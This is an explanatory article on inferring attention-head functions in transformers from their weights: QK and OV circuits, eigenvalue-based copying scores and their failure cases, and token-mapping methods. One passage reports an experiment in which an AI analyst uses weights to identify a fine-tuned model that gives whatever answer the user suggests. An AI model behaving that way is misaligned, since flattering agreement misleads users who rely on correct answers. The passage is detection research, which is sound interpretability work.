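# Inferring what attention heads do from their weights and activations, and the limits of spectral methods

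## What an attention head computes and what a matrix spectrum measures

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer predicts text one piece at a time, and its heads carry information from earlier pieces to later ones. Each head consists of four matrices, tables of numbers learned in training. Nobody decides beforehand what a head should do, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, have to work it out afterwards. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model in Elhelo and Geva's *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers.

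Nobody can inspect 5,120 heads by eye. One family of methods therefore summarizes each head as a spectrum, a list of numbers computed with linear algebra from either the head's matrices or vectors recorded while the model runs. Researchers hope to infer from these numbers what the head does. To judge whether this works, we need to know what a head computes and what the numbers in a spectrum measure.

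### From text to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix W_E has one column of 768 numbers for each token. The model looks up a token's column and adds a vector for the token's position. The sum is the initial value of that token's residual stream, the vector that every later layer reads from and adds to.

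Twelve layers follow, each with 12 attention heads and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP). An unembedding matrix W_U then turns the final vector at each position into 50,257 logits, one score for every candidate next token. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which retrains the model from scratch, gives the same configuration and notes that GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so W_U is the transpose of W_E.

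Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as one block, with their results joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that cutting this matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the same result, with each head adding its own output to the residual stream. Each head can therefore be studied separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

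### One head, step by step

Write x_i for the residual stream vector at position i. A head in GPT-2 small then does the following.

1. It multiplies x_i by three matrices to get a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. Each has only 64 numbers; 64 is the head dimension.
2. For position i and every position j up to and including i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. This is the attention score. The head divides it by 8, the square root of 64.
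3. Softmax turns the scaled scores for position i into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to 1. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. The head averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies r_i by W_O, which takes 64 numbers back up to 768, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate results, and substitution removes them. The score is

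q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j,

and the output is

W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

An attention head's query, key, value and output matrices act only through two products. The QK matrix scores how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV matrix turns what is stored at the attended position into what the head writes.

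| Matrix | Size in GPT-2 small | Use |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × 50,257 | token to residual stream |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 each | residual stream to query, key, value |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | averaged values back to residual stream |
| W_QK, W_OV | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | attention score; what the head writes |
| W_U | 50,257 × 768 | residual stream to logits |

This leaves out two details. GPT-2 adds constant vectors (biases) inside each head. It also normalises every residual vector before the head reads it, which means subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying a learned gain and offset. Elhage and colleagues show how to fold all of this into the neighbouring matrices except the division, which rescales each vector by its own factor, so the two formulas hold up to that factor.

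### Where to look and what to move

Elhage and colleagues justify the split into QK and OV by imagining two runs of the same model on the same text. They record every head's attention weights in the first run, then make the heads use those weights in the second instead of computing new ones. With the attention patterns frozen, the logits of their small models, which have attention layers but no MLPs, become a linear function of the input tokens. The MLPs in GPT-2 small keep the model as a whole nonlinear, but once a single head's attention weights are fixed, its output is still a linear function of its input vectors. The head applies W_OV to each attended vector and averages the results using those weights.

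The separation between the QK and OV matrices also limits what a head can express. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK matrix determines how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix determines which words "keep" promotes, regardless of which word is attending to it. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of one-layer models.

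Spectral methods suit W_OV better than W_QK. W_OV is a linear map from vectors to vectors, and linear algebra has many tools for describing such maps. W_QK takes two vectors and returns a score, which then goes through a softmax with the scores for the other keys. Adding the same amount to every key's score for a given query leaves the attention weights unchanged. Part of W_QK can therefore be large and have no effect, but the spectrum of W_QK will still include it.

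### Which numbers belong to the head

A researcher could also compute spectra of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O one at a time. This is a mistake, or at least a weak procedure, and the reason is a short calculation. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix M. Replace W_K with M W_K, and W_Q with (M^-1)^T W_Q. The new QK product is

W_Q^T M^-1 M W_K = W_Q^T W_K,

which is the old one. Every query and key has changed and no score has. With M equal to ten times the identity, the keys become ten times longer and the queries ten times shorter. A second matrix N, chosen independently, does the same on the other side: W_V becomes N W_V, W_O becomes W_O N^-1, and W_OV stays put. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out both symmetries; it deals with merging separately trained models, where such hidden differences get in the way.

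*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for the bare attention formula, two sets of weights for a layer give the same output on every possible input only if they differ by changes of basis like M and N inside each head and a reordering of the heads. W_QK and W_OV are therefore the right objects to study, because any change to them other than reordering the heads changes the layer's output on some input. The theorem requires that the head dimension not exceed the model's width, that the products have the full rank their shape allows, and that no two heads in the layer share a QK product. Randomly initialised weights practically always meet these conditions.

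Rotary position encoding, common in newer models, complicates this a little. It rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which puts a rotation between W_Q^T and W_K. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that the only changes of basis that leave the scores unchanged are then rotations and rescalings within each two-dimensional plane of the rotation. W_QK is still independent of the basis, but it gives the score only when the query and key are at the same position. GPT-2 does not use rotary encoding.

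### Rank, eigenvalues, singular values, principal components

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) sends an input (a, b) to (a + 2b) times (1, 2). Every output lies on one line, so the rank is 1, and the input (2, −1) vanishes. W_OV has 768 rows and columns, but everything passes through 64 numbers on the way, so its rank cannot exceed 64. At least 704 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions make no difference to what a given head writes. (Effective rank, a looser notion, counts the directions that carry most of a matrix's size. Several formulas for it exist.)

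A nonzero vector x is an eigenvector of the matrix A, with eigenvalue λ, if Ax = λx, meaning that the output lies along the same line as x. The textbook chapter *Eigenvalues and Singular Values* (2013) uses the matrix with rows (1/4, 3/4) and (1, 1/2). It maps (3, 4) to (3.75, 5), which is 5/4 as long and points the same way, and (1, −1) to (−1/2, 1/2), which is half as long and reversed, so its eigenvalues are 5/4 and −1/2. Eigenvalues require the input and output to be in the same space. W_V maps 768 numbers to 64, and for a rectangular matrix like that, "the whole idea of eigenvalues is shot", as the lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* puts it. W_OV maps the residual stream to itself, so it does have eigenvalues, and a positive one marks a direction that the head writes back pointing the same way. The copying score, the best-known spectral test, is based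 on this fact.

Singular values measure only how much a matrix stretches vectors. Any matrix, rectangular or square, amounts to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The singular values are the stretch factors, and they are never negative. The identity (rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)), its negative, and the quarter turn (rows (0, −1) and (1, 0)) all have singular values 1 and 1, since none of them changes any vector's length. Their eigenvalues are 1 and 1 for the identity, −1 and −1 for its negative, and i and −i for the quarter turn. As OV matrices, they would respectively copy a vector, cancel it, and turn it into something unrelated, but the singular values don't distinguish these cases.

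A matrix can also have a large effect when all its eigenvalues are zero. The matrix with rows (0, 5) and (0, 0) sends (0, 1) to (5, 0). Its singular values are 5 and 0, but both eigenvalues are 0 because the output is perpendicular to the input. A head that responded to one direction, "this token is a country", and wrote a perpendicular one, "the next token is a capital", would likewise have a large singular value and only zero eigenvalues. In general, a matrix that reads along a unit vector v and writes σ times a unit vector u has singular value σ and eigenvalue σ(v·u), so the eigenvalue also depends on how closely the two directions align. Singular values and eigenvalues match, up to sign, when a matrix is symmetric, but nothing in a transformer makes W_OV symmetric. The same textbook chapter has a 3-by-3 example with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 and singular values of about 817, 2.47 and 0.003.

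Confusing eigenvalues with singular values has caused at least one published error. For any matrices A and B whose products both exist, AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can compute the nonzero eigenvalues of W_O W_V from the smaller 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_O. Singular values do not follow this rule. The software behind *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* applied it to a norm that depends on singular values, which caused an error in one diagram of how heads in different layers feed one another. The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads.

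If W_K has rank 64, we can choose M to give it any 64 positive singular values, and a compensating change to W_Q keeps every attention score the same. A steep spectrum for W_K alone may reflect something about training, but it gives no information about which tokens the head attends to.

Principal components describe data. Suppose a researcher records four two-dimensional activations: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is zero, and their covariance matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The variances along them are its eigenvalues, 4 and 1, so the first diagonal carries 80 per cent of the variance. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* explains that the same variances can be found by squaring the singular values of the centred data matrix and dividing by the number of data points.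 An activation spectrum therefore depends on the text the researcher chose to run as well as on the head, whereas a weight spectrum depends only on the head.

### The question, and three senses of "function"

Some current methods rely heavily on the assumption that a head's spectrum shows whether the head applies a simple rule that a few directions can carry or a more complex computation spread over many of its 64 dimensions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) records a head's output at one position over a batch of prompts and computes the singular values of the resulting table. It treats the head as independent of content if the outputs all fall along one direction, and as dependent on content if they spread over many. Such inferences have a mixed record. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) compared the QK spectra of GPT-2's 144 heads with their known roles and found the opposite of what it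 had predicted in its preregistration about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

The rank of a head's OV matrix limits how many directions take part in its computation, but it doesn't measure how easily a person can describe that computation. For example, a head that copies a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream unchanged would have 64 equal singular values, the highest rank possible for that head, yet "copy" would describe it completely. Another head could have a single nonzero singular value whose input direction mixes dates, closing brackets and French verbs. Its rank would be 1, but nobody could state its rule in a sentence.

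"What a head does" is also ambiguous. It can mean the head's effect on particular tokens, on typical text, or on every input it could receive. The best-documented example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0), which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Copy Suppression*. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found that heads like it systematically push against the correct answer, which is odd for a trained component. This behavior makes more sense on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes "war" more likely.

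McDougall and colleagues checked this for individual tokens by multiplying out the weights. For 84.70 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. They then ran the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and removed everything the head does except this suppression, which preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

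The two senses do not always agree this well. Elhelo and Geva scored heads in Llama-3.1 8B from weights alone and compared the scores with the heads' outputs on short prompts. For the relation between a country and its capital, the correlation was 0.85 whether or not the head could attend to the surrounding words. For the relation between a word and its last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the rest of the prompt. They note that testing on prompts has drawbacks too, because a head may behave differently on inputs that nobody thought to try.

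Weights can support claims about every input, which no sample of text can establish. Bento defines a number, computed from W_Q and W_K, that measures how much a head's scores can vary with distance under rotary encoding. If it is zero, the scores are the same at all the distances tested, whatever the input. A large value means that the head can respond to position, though it may still ignore position on any given text. Similarly, a direction with a large singular value may go unused by the head if no vector that arises in real text points along it.

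## Eigenvalues of the OV matrix as a test for copying

The simplest thing a head can do with a token it attends to is copy it, by raising that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues found that copying is common by examining the expanded OV matrix, M = W_U W_OV W_E, of the heads in their one-layer models. Column s of M lists what the head adds to the logit of every token when it attends fully to token s. Most heads devoted much of their capacity to raising the logit of token s itself and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Some heads also copied words that the tokenizer had split differently the second time. For example, the tokenizer keeps "Ralph" whole after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. When these heads reach "R", they attend back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

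With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read individually. Elhage and colleagues therefore used its eigenvalues to compute a single number per head, intended to detect copying.

### From eigenvectors to a score

M maps a combination of tokens, written as one number per token, to a set of logits, also one per token. Because the input and output have the same length, M has eigenvalues, and each of its eigenvectors is a combination of tokens. If the eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. The combination might be all the plural words, or all the words with a given first letter. Usually an eigenvector has both positive and negative entries, so it is closer to two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words, where each group raises the logits of its own members and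 lowers those of the other. A negative λ reverses these effects, so the combination lowers its own logits. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation, in which the head turns one combination of tokens into another.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their heads before training. A trained head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is therefore unusual, and copying would explain it. The copying score condenses this into

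copying score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|.

The imaginary parts of each complex pair cancel in the numerator, so the score is always a real number between −1 and 1. A pair a ± bi adds 2a to the numerator and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator, so rotation moves the score towards 0. A head that multiplied every combination of tokens by the same positive number would score 1.

The nonzero eigenvalues of M can be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix, which avoids working directly with a 50,257-by-50,257 matrix for each of the 144 heads. M is the product AB, where A = W_U W_O is 50,257 by 64 and B = W_V W_E is 64 by 50,257. As with W_O W_V, reversing the order keeps the nonzero eigenvalues, because ABx = λx implies BA(Bx) = λ(Bx), and Bx is nonzero whenever λ is. The reversed product is the 64-by-64 matrix BA = W_V (W_E W_U) W_O. The 768-by-768 matrix W_E W_U is the same for every head, so it only needs to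 be computed once.

By this score, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues had seen in the large entries of M. They then plotted each head of a two-layer model by its OV score and the corresponding score for its QK matrix, and every induction head fell in the extreme corner where both are positive. Other heads are less clear-cut. For example, *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* reports a score of 0.615 for a head in a character-level model.

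Elhage and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what should count as a "copying matrix". In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the words' tokens, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. They also warned that the eigenvectors of M need not be perpendicular, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower the logit of a token it reads. They called positive eigenvalues strong evidence that a matrix is "copying on average", but not proof that it copies in every sense.

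### Two matrices with perfect scores

Their warning is easy to check with a vocabulary of two tokens. Let M have rows (3, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1), where columns are source tokens and rows are output tokens. The trace is 3 − 1 = 2 and the determinant is −3 + 3.75 = 0.75. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 2λ + 0.75 = 0, so they are 1.5 and 0.5, and the copying score is (1.5 + 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1.

The second column is (2.5, −1), so when the head attends to the second token, it adds 2.5 to the first token's logit and subtracts 1 from the second's. The first column is (3, −1.5), so attending to the first token also favours the first token. The head favours the first token whichever token it attends to, yet it has a perfect copying score.

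This happens because the eigenvectors, (5, −3) for 1.5 and (1, −1) for 0.5, are only about 14 degrees apart. To write the second token alone, (0, 1), as a combination of them, we need a large amount of each with opposite signs, (2.5, −1.5) plus (−2.5, 2.5). M multiplies the first part by 1.5 and the second by 0.5. Neither part changes sign, but their first entries no longer cancel and their second entries now add up to a negative number, so the sum is (2.5, −1).

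A symmetric matrix cannot do this. Its eigenvectors u_i are perpendicular and we can give them length 1, so M = Σ_i λ_i u_i u_i^T, and the effect of token t on its own logit is

M_tt = Σ_i λ_i u_i(t)²,

where u_i(t) is the entry of u_i for token t. The squares are never negative, so if no eigenvalue is negative, no token lowers its own logit.

The converse does not hold, since the matrix above has real, positive eigenvalues but is not symmetric. After *A Mathematical Framework* made the eigenvalue test popular, at least one paper, *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023), wrongly concluded from real, positive eigenvalues that the OV matrix is symmetric and positive definite.

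For the second example, let M have rows (1, 100) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are 1, so the score is again 1, and both diagonal entries are positive too. But attending to the second token adds 100 to the first token's logit and only 1 to its own, so the head is most naturally described as mapping the second token to the first. Symmetry limits this failure but doesn't rule it out. In a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, an off-diagonal entry M_st has absolute value at most √(M_ss M_tt), so the largest entry in the matrix is always on the diagonal. The matrix with rows (100, 9) and (9, 1) is symmetric and has two positive eigenvalues, yet attending to the second token still adds 9 to the first token's logit and only 1 to its own.

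The same example shows another weakness. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it can change the eigenvalues. Subtracting 0.5 from both entries of the first column of the matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 1), and 50.5 from both entries of the second, gives rows (0.5, 49.5) and (−0.5, −49.5). The new matrix changes the model's probabilities exactly as the old one did, but its eigenvalues are 0 and −49, so the score goes from 1 to −1. The effect will usually be smaller in a real model, because a uniform shift of the logits is one of two dimensions with two tokens but one of 50,257 with a vocabulary of that size. Removing the shift before computing a score is still sensible, and can be done by subtracting from each column of W_U its average over the vocabulary.

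To find out whether a given head is at risk, we can compare the sum of the squared entries of M, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, with the sum of its squared eigenvalue magnitudes. The two sums are equal when the eigenvectors are perpendicular, and otherwise the first is larger. For the first example they are 18.5 and 2.5, and for the second 10,002 and 2. This doesn't require forming the full matrix, because with A and B as before, the sum of squared entries of AB is the trace of (A^T A)(B B^T), a product of two 64-by-64 matrices. If the gap is small, positive eigenvalues mean roughly what they seem to mean, but if it is large, the score should be checked against the entries of M.

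### Counts, traces, diagonals and top-k tests

Later authors often describe the test loosely. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents it as the number of positive real eigenvalues. This count can disagree with the ratio, which weights each eigenvalue by its size. A head with eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 has one positive eigenvalue out of four, which looks like anti-copying, but its copying score is 7/13, or about 0.54.

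*ReDeEP* (2024), a method for detecting hallucination when a model answers from retrieved documents, uses the trace of M instead of its eigenvalues, on the grounds that eigenvalues of such large matrices take too much computation. The swap to a d_head-sized matrix already removes most of that computation. The trace is also a poor guide to how many eigenvalues are positive. In the example just given it is 7, although three of the four eigenvalues are negative. The trace is exactly the numerator of the copying score, but without the denominator it grows with the size of the head's weights, so traces are hard to compare between heads. *ReDeEP* adjusts its estimate with Gershgorin's theorem, which places every eigenvalue inside one of a set of discs. Each disc is centred on a diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. A row of M has about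 50,000 other entries, so most discs will probably be wide enough to contain both positive and negative numbers.

Checking each diagonal entry separately avoids some of these problems. This catches the first of the two failing matrices, where one of the two tokens lowers its own logit, but misses the second. A stricter test is whether a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least is among the k tokens whose logits it raises most. Elhage and colleagues suggested allowing k above 1 because a vocabulary contains near-duplicates, such as the same word with a capital or a leading space. In their one-layer model, all these measures indicated copying.

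| Test | Rows (1, 0), (0, 1) | Rows (3, 2.5), (−1.5, −1) | Rows (1, 100), (0, 1) | Rows (100, 9), (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 101 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit most | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The best-known top-k test comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they named name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's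 OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five logits. Over 1,000 samples, it was there more than 95 per cent of the time for each name mover and less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Their procedure improves on the eigenvalue score in three ways. They test only names, because their claim is about names, so the head's treatment of other tokens cannot affect the result. A head that maps every name to "Mary" would fail their test, though its eigenvalues could still be positive. They also feed in the residual stream after the first MLP instead of the raw embedding, which matters in GPT-2 small. When McDougall and colleagues deleted W_E from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers hardly need the raw embedding, so a copying score computed from W_E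 describes the head's response to a vector that the model barely uses. Elhage and colleagues did not face this problem, since their models had no MLPs. The remedy is to replace W_E with a matrix of the same shape whose columns are the first MLP's output for each token, and the 64-by-64 shortcut still works.

The drawback of the top-k test is that someone must choose the tokens. Elhelo and Geva start from a list of relations and score every head on each. They independently classed all three name movers as copying names, but found that the same heads also implement many other relations.

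### Copying heads that hardly attend

M describes what a head would write if it attended to a token. Whether the head ever attends to that token depends on the QK matrix, which the copying score leaves out. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports two relevant experiments, both with the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as the analyst.

In the first, Kundu trained three small character-level transformers on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, deleted their embeddings and unembeddings, and asked Claude to find the copying heads from the remaining weights without running the models. In all 15 runs, Claude computed the spectra of each head's OV and QK products and measured how strongly earlier heads feed later ones. Kundu had independently measured the heads' induction scores on random text repeated twice, and exactly one head in each model passed the threshold for an induction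 head. Claude named that head in every run. On the Python and English models, it also named other heads in the same layer, whose induction scores were only 0.03 to 0.19. The weights were therefore enough to produce a shortlist, but Claude used both the spectra and the links between heads, and the experiment cannot separate their contributions.

The second experiment used three pairs of fine-tuned Gemma models with 270 million parameters. In each pair, one model had learned to give whatever answer the user suggested, and the other to give the correct answer. Given the weights and the shared embedding, Claude computed how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3" compared with random sets of tokens. It found stronger copying in the late layers of one model, and correctly picked the model that follows suggestions in all six runs, two for each pair. It attributed the difference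 to heads in layers 16 and 17, but these put only about 0.08 of their attention on the suggested answer, which fell short of the margin Kundu had set in advance. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named heads in layers 11 and 12, and these passed. Kundu did not ablate the late heads, so they may still contribute something. Claude could identify the right model from strong copying in the OV matrix, but could not reliably identify the heads that read the user's suggestion.

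Even when a head attends to a token and copies it, the head's effect on behaviour may come from something else it writes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes this point about a head with a copying output score of 0.674 and strong attention to a repeated name. The paper treats both facts as descriptive and bases its claim that such heads copy on an intervention that replaces the value at the attended position with that of a different name. The heads' contribution would stay the same if they merely wrote towards whichever name repeats, but would change with the swapped value if they carry the name stored at that position.

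### Negative eigenvalues

By the argument above, a negative eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens lowers its own logits. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_OV that attend mainly to the current token. They suggested that these heads delete information by reading something from the residual stream and writing its negative back, which frees up space. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small has the same kind of OV matrix but attends to earlier tokens, so the sign of the eigenvalues does not distinguish the two kinds of head.

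McDougall and colleagues tested that head without eigenvalues, by ranking each token's effect on its own logit within its column, with the first MLP's output as the embedding. The self-effect was among the lowest 5 per cent in 98.86 per cent of columns. With a diagonal like that, the trace and the copying score are almost certainly negative. The ranking also identifies the tokens that escape suppression, which a single score would not. They are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the", which a model has little reason to repeat just because they have appeared once. On real text, where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed in 42 per cent of cases. In 90 per cent of those, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". This suppression of related tokens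 fits the picture of an eigenvector as a group of tokens better than it fits a clean negative diagonal.

Wang and colleagues had already identified this head as one of two "negative name movers". They reran their top-five test with the sign of the OV matrix flipped, and the two heads scored 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies a model trained on affine recurrences (sequences in which each vector is a fixed linear function of the last, plus a constant) and labels the second-layer heads as negative copiers based on their eigenvalue scores. A plot of one head's OV matrix also supports the label, because it resembles the negative of the identity. The plot is much stronger evidence than the score, since non-perpendicular eigenvectors cause little trouble in a matrix close to minus the identity.

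Antonym heads, which raise the logit of "cold" when they attend to "hot", show why the extra evidence is needed. A researcher searched for them in 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. The researcher chose 54 pairs of opposites, passed the 108 words through each model's first layer, multiplied the results by a head's OV matrix and then the unembedding, and kept only the logits of the same 108 words. This gives a 108-by-108 table, small enough to inspect by eye. If the first word of every pair is listed before all the second words, an antonym head shows up as two diagonal stripes off the main diagonal. Eleven of the 13 models seem to contain one. The best antonym head in Pythia-1b, which has a billion parameters, gave the listed opposite the highest score for a little over 60 per cent of the words. Some of its misses were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud" where the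 list had "quiet".

The largest eigenvalues of these heads have negative real parts and almost no imaginary part. The researcher proposes that the head flips the direction that separates "hot" from "cold" and keeps the direction they share, which marks both as temperatures. An attempt to isolate and manipulate the flipped directions gave no clear result. An example with a single pair of words shows that the idea is algebraically sound, and that the score alone would reveal little.

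| What the head does with "hot" and "cold" | Rows of the matrix | Eigenvalues | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the word it reads | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Raises both words | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| Raises the opposite | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Raises the opposite, lowers the word it reads | (−1, 1), (1, −1) | 0 and −2 | −1 |
| Lowers the word it reads | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −1 and −1 | −1 |

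All five matrices are symmetric, so non-orthogonal eigenvectors do not explain the ambiguity in the score. A head that promotes a word's opposite and suppresses the word itself has the same score as a copy suppressor, and the search found such a head in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A head that promotes every word in a category has the same score as a copier, and the search found such heads too. Telling these heads apart requires looking at the eigenvectors or the matrix entries. Restricting M to a chosen list of words makes this possible, but it cannot show whether the head promotes "cold" more than the roughly 50,000 words not on the list. In an ablation test, the highest-scoring head was the one whose removal most damaged antonym prediction in only two of four models.

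### A two-head model labelled from its eigenvalues

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, applies the eigenvalue method to a much smaller version of the task that Wang and colleagues studied. Each input is a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a separator, and the model must output the name that appeared once. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs. The model has no MLPs or normalisation, and its residual stream has eight dimensions. A one-layer model with a single head copies both names about equally and gives each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads of four dimensions each, the model gets every input right.

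Adhikari labels the two heads partly from plots of their eigenvalues. The first has a copying OV matrix. The second has real, positive eigenvalues for one half and complex eigenvalues with negative real parts for the other, and Adhikari takes this to mean that it copies along some directions and subtracts the other name's logit along others. On this account the first head adds up the two candidates and the second supplies the contrast between them. (The paper calls the copying score a "fraction of positive eigenvalues", although it reports a value of −0.65 for one QK matrix, which no fraction can take.)

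The other evidence about the first head is also consistent with copying. The head attends to both of the opening names, whichever of them is repeated later, and its output at the separator is closest to the sum of the two names' directions. When Adhikari gives all six names the same averaged embedding, so that the model cannot tell them apart, the head's attention pattern stays the same, which suggests that it picks its targets by position.

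The second head's eigenvalues alone don't justify its label. The projection does support the word "contrastive", because the head's output lies closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, though it also has some component along the sum. But M has one column for each name, and that column is the same whether the name is correct or incorrect in a given input. The head can therefore favour the correct name only by giving the two names different amounts of attention. It could attend more to the correct name and copy it, or attend more to the incorrect name and suppress it. Either would produce an output along the difference. Adhikari's attention maps don't rule out either explanation, because they show the head attending to both the repeated name's second mention and the unrepeated name. A spectrum with positive and negative real parts is also consistent with either.

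Adhikari does not report the direct test for the two-head model, which would be to delete the complex pair from the second head's OV matrix and see whether the wrong name's logit rises. The remaining experiments test other things. When the model is retrained without position information, it gets about 70 per cent of inputs right, and its two heads attend in much the same way, mainly to the correct name. So the heads' different roles depend on position information, but the retrained model has different weights, so this result cannot confirm what the original heads do. The ablations of queries, keys and values were done on another model, with two layers of one head each.

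## Reading token-to-token mappings off the weights

Because the copying score is a single number, a head that copies words can have the same score as a head that raises the logits of every word in the same category as the input. The expanded OV matrix distinguishes them. If "Paris" is near the top of the column for "France" and "Cairo" is near the top of the column for "Egypt", the head probably maps countries to capitals.

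*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) turned this into a general method, which multiplies any weight matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by the embeddings and treats the result as a table over the vocabulary. For a QK matrix, the table links tokens at the querying position with tokens at the attended position.

A head's OV table is too large to read in full, so researchers need a way to choose which entries to look at. Elhelo and Geva propose two methods, together called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). The first scores every head in the model on a given relation, such as country to capital. The second finds the tokens on which a given head acts most strongly.

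### Scoring every head on a known relation

A relation R is a list D_R of token pairs (s, t), such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's score on R is the share of pairs whose target t is among the k largest entries in the column for s:

φ_R(M) = (1/|D_R|) Σ_{(s,t) in D_R} 1[t is in the top k of column s of M],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Applying the same formula to −M finds heads that suppress the target. This is the top-five test for name movers, extended to any list of pairs. Ranking within a column avoids one weakness of the copying score, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the ranking as it was. A longer source embedding doesn't change the ranking either. A long unembedding vector can, since it pushes a target token towards the top or bottom of every column.

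Elhelo and Geva set k to 10 for GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, except for copying and name copying, where they set it to 1 to measure more strictly. For the two Llama-3.1 models they used 25, and 3 for copying and name copying, because Llama's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens instead of about 50,000 and often has more tokens for the same concept. For "love" it includes German, French and Italian words as well as the English variants, and these can all take up top places in a column.

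A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15 per cent. For Llama, the country-to-capital list has 45 pairs, so seven correct capitals are enough. A head that ranked 50,000 tokens at random would put a given target in its top ten only about once in 5,000 tries, so even this low threshold is far above chance.

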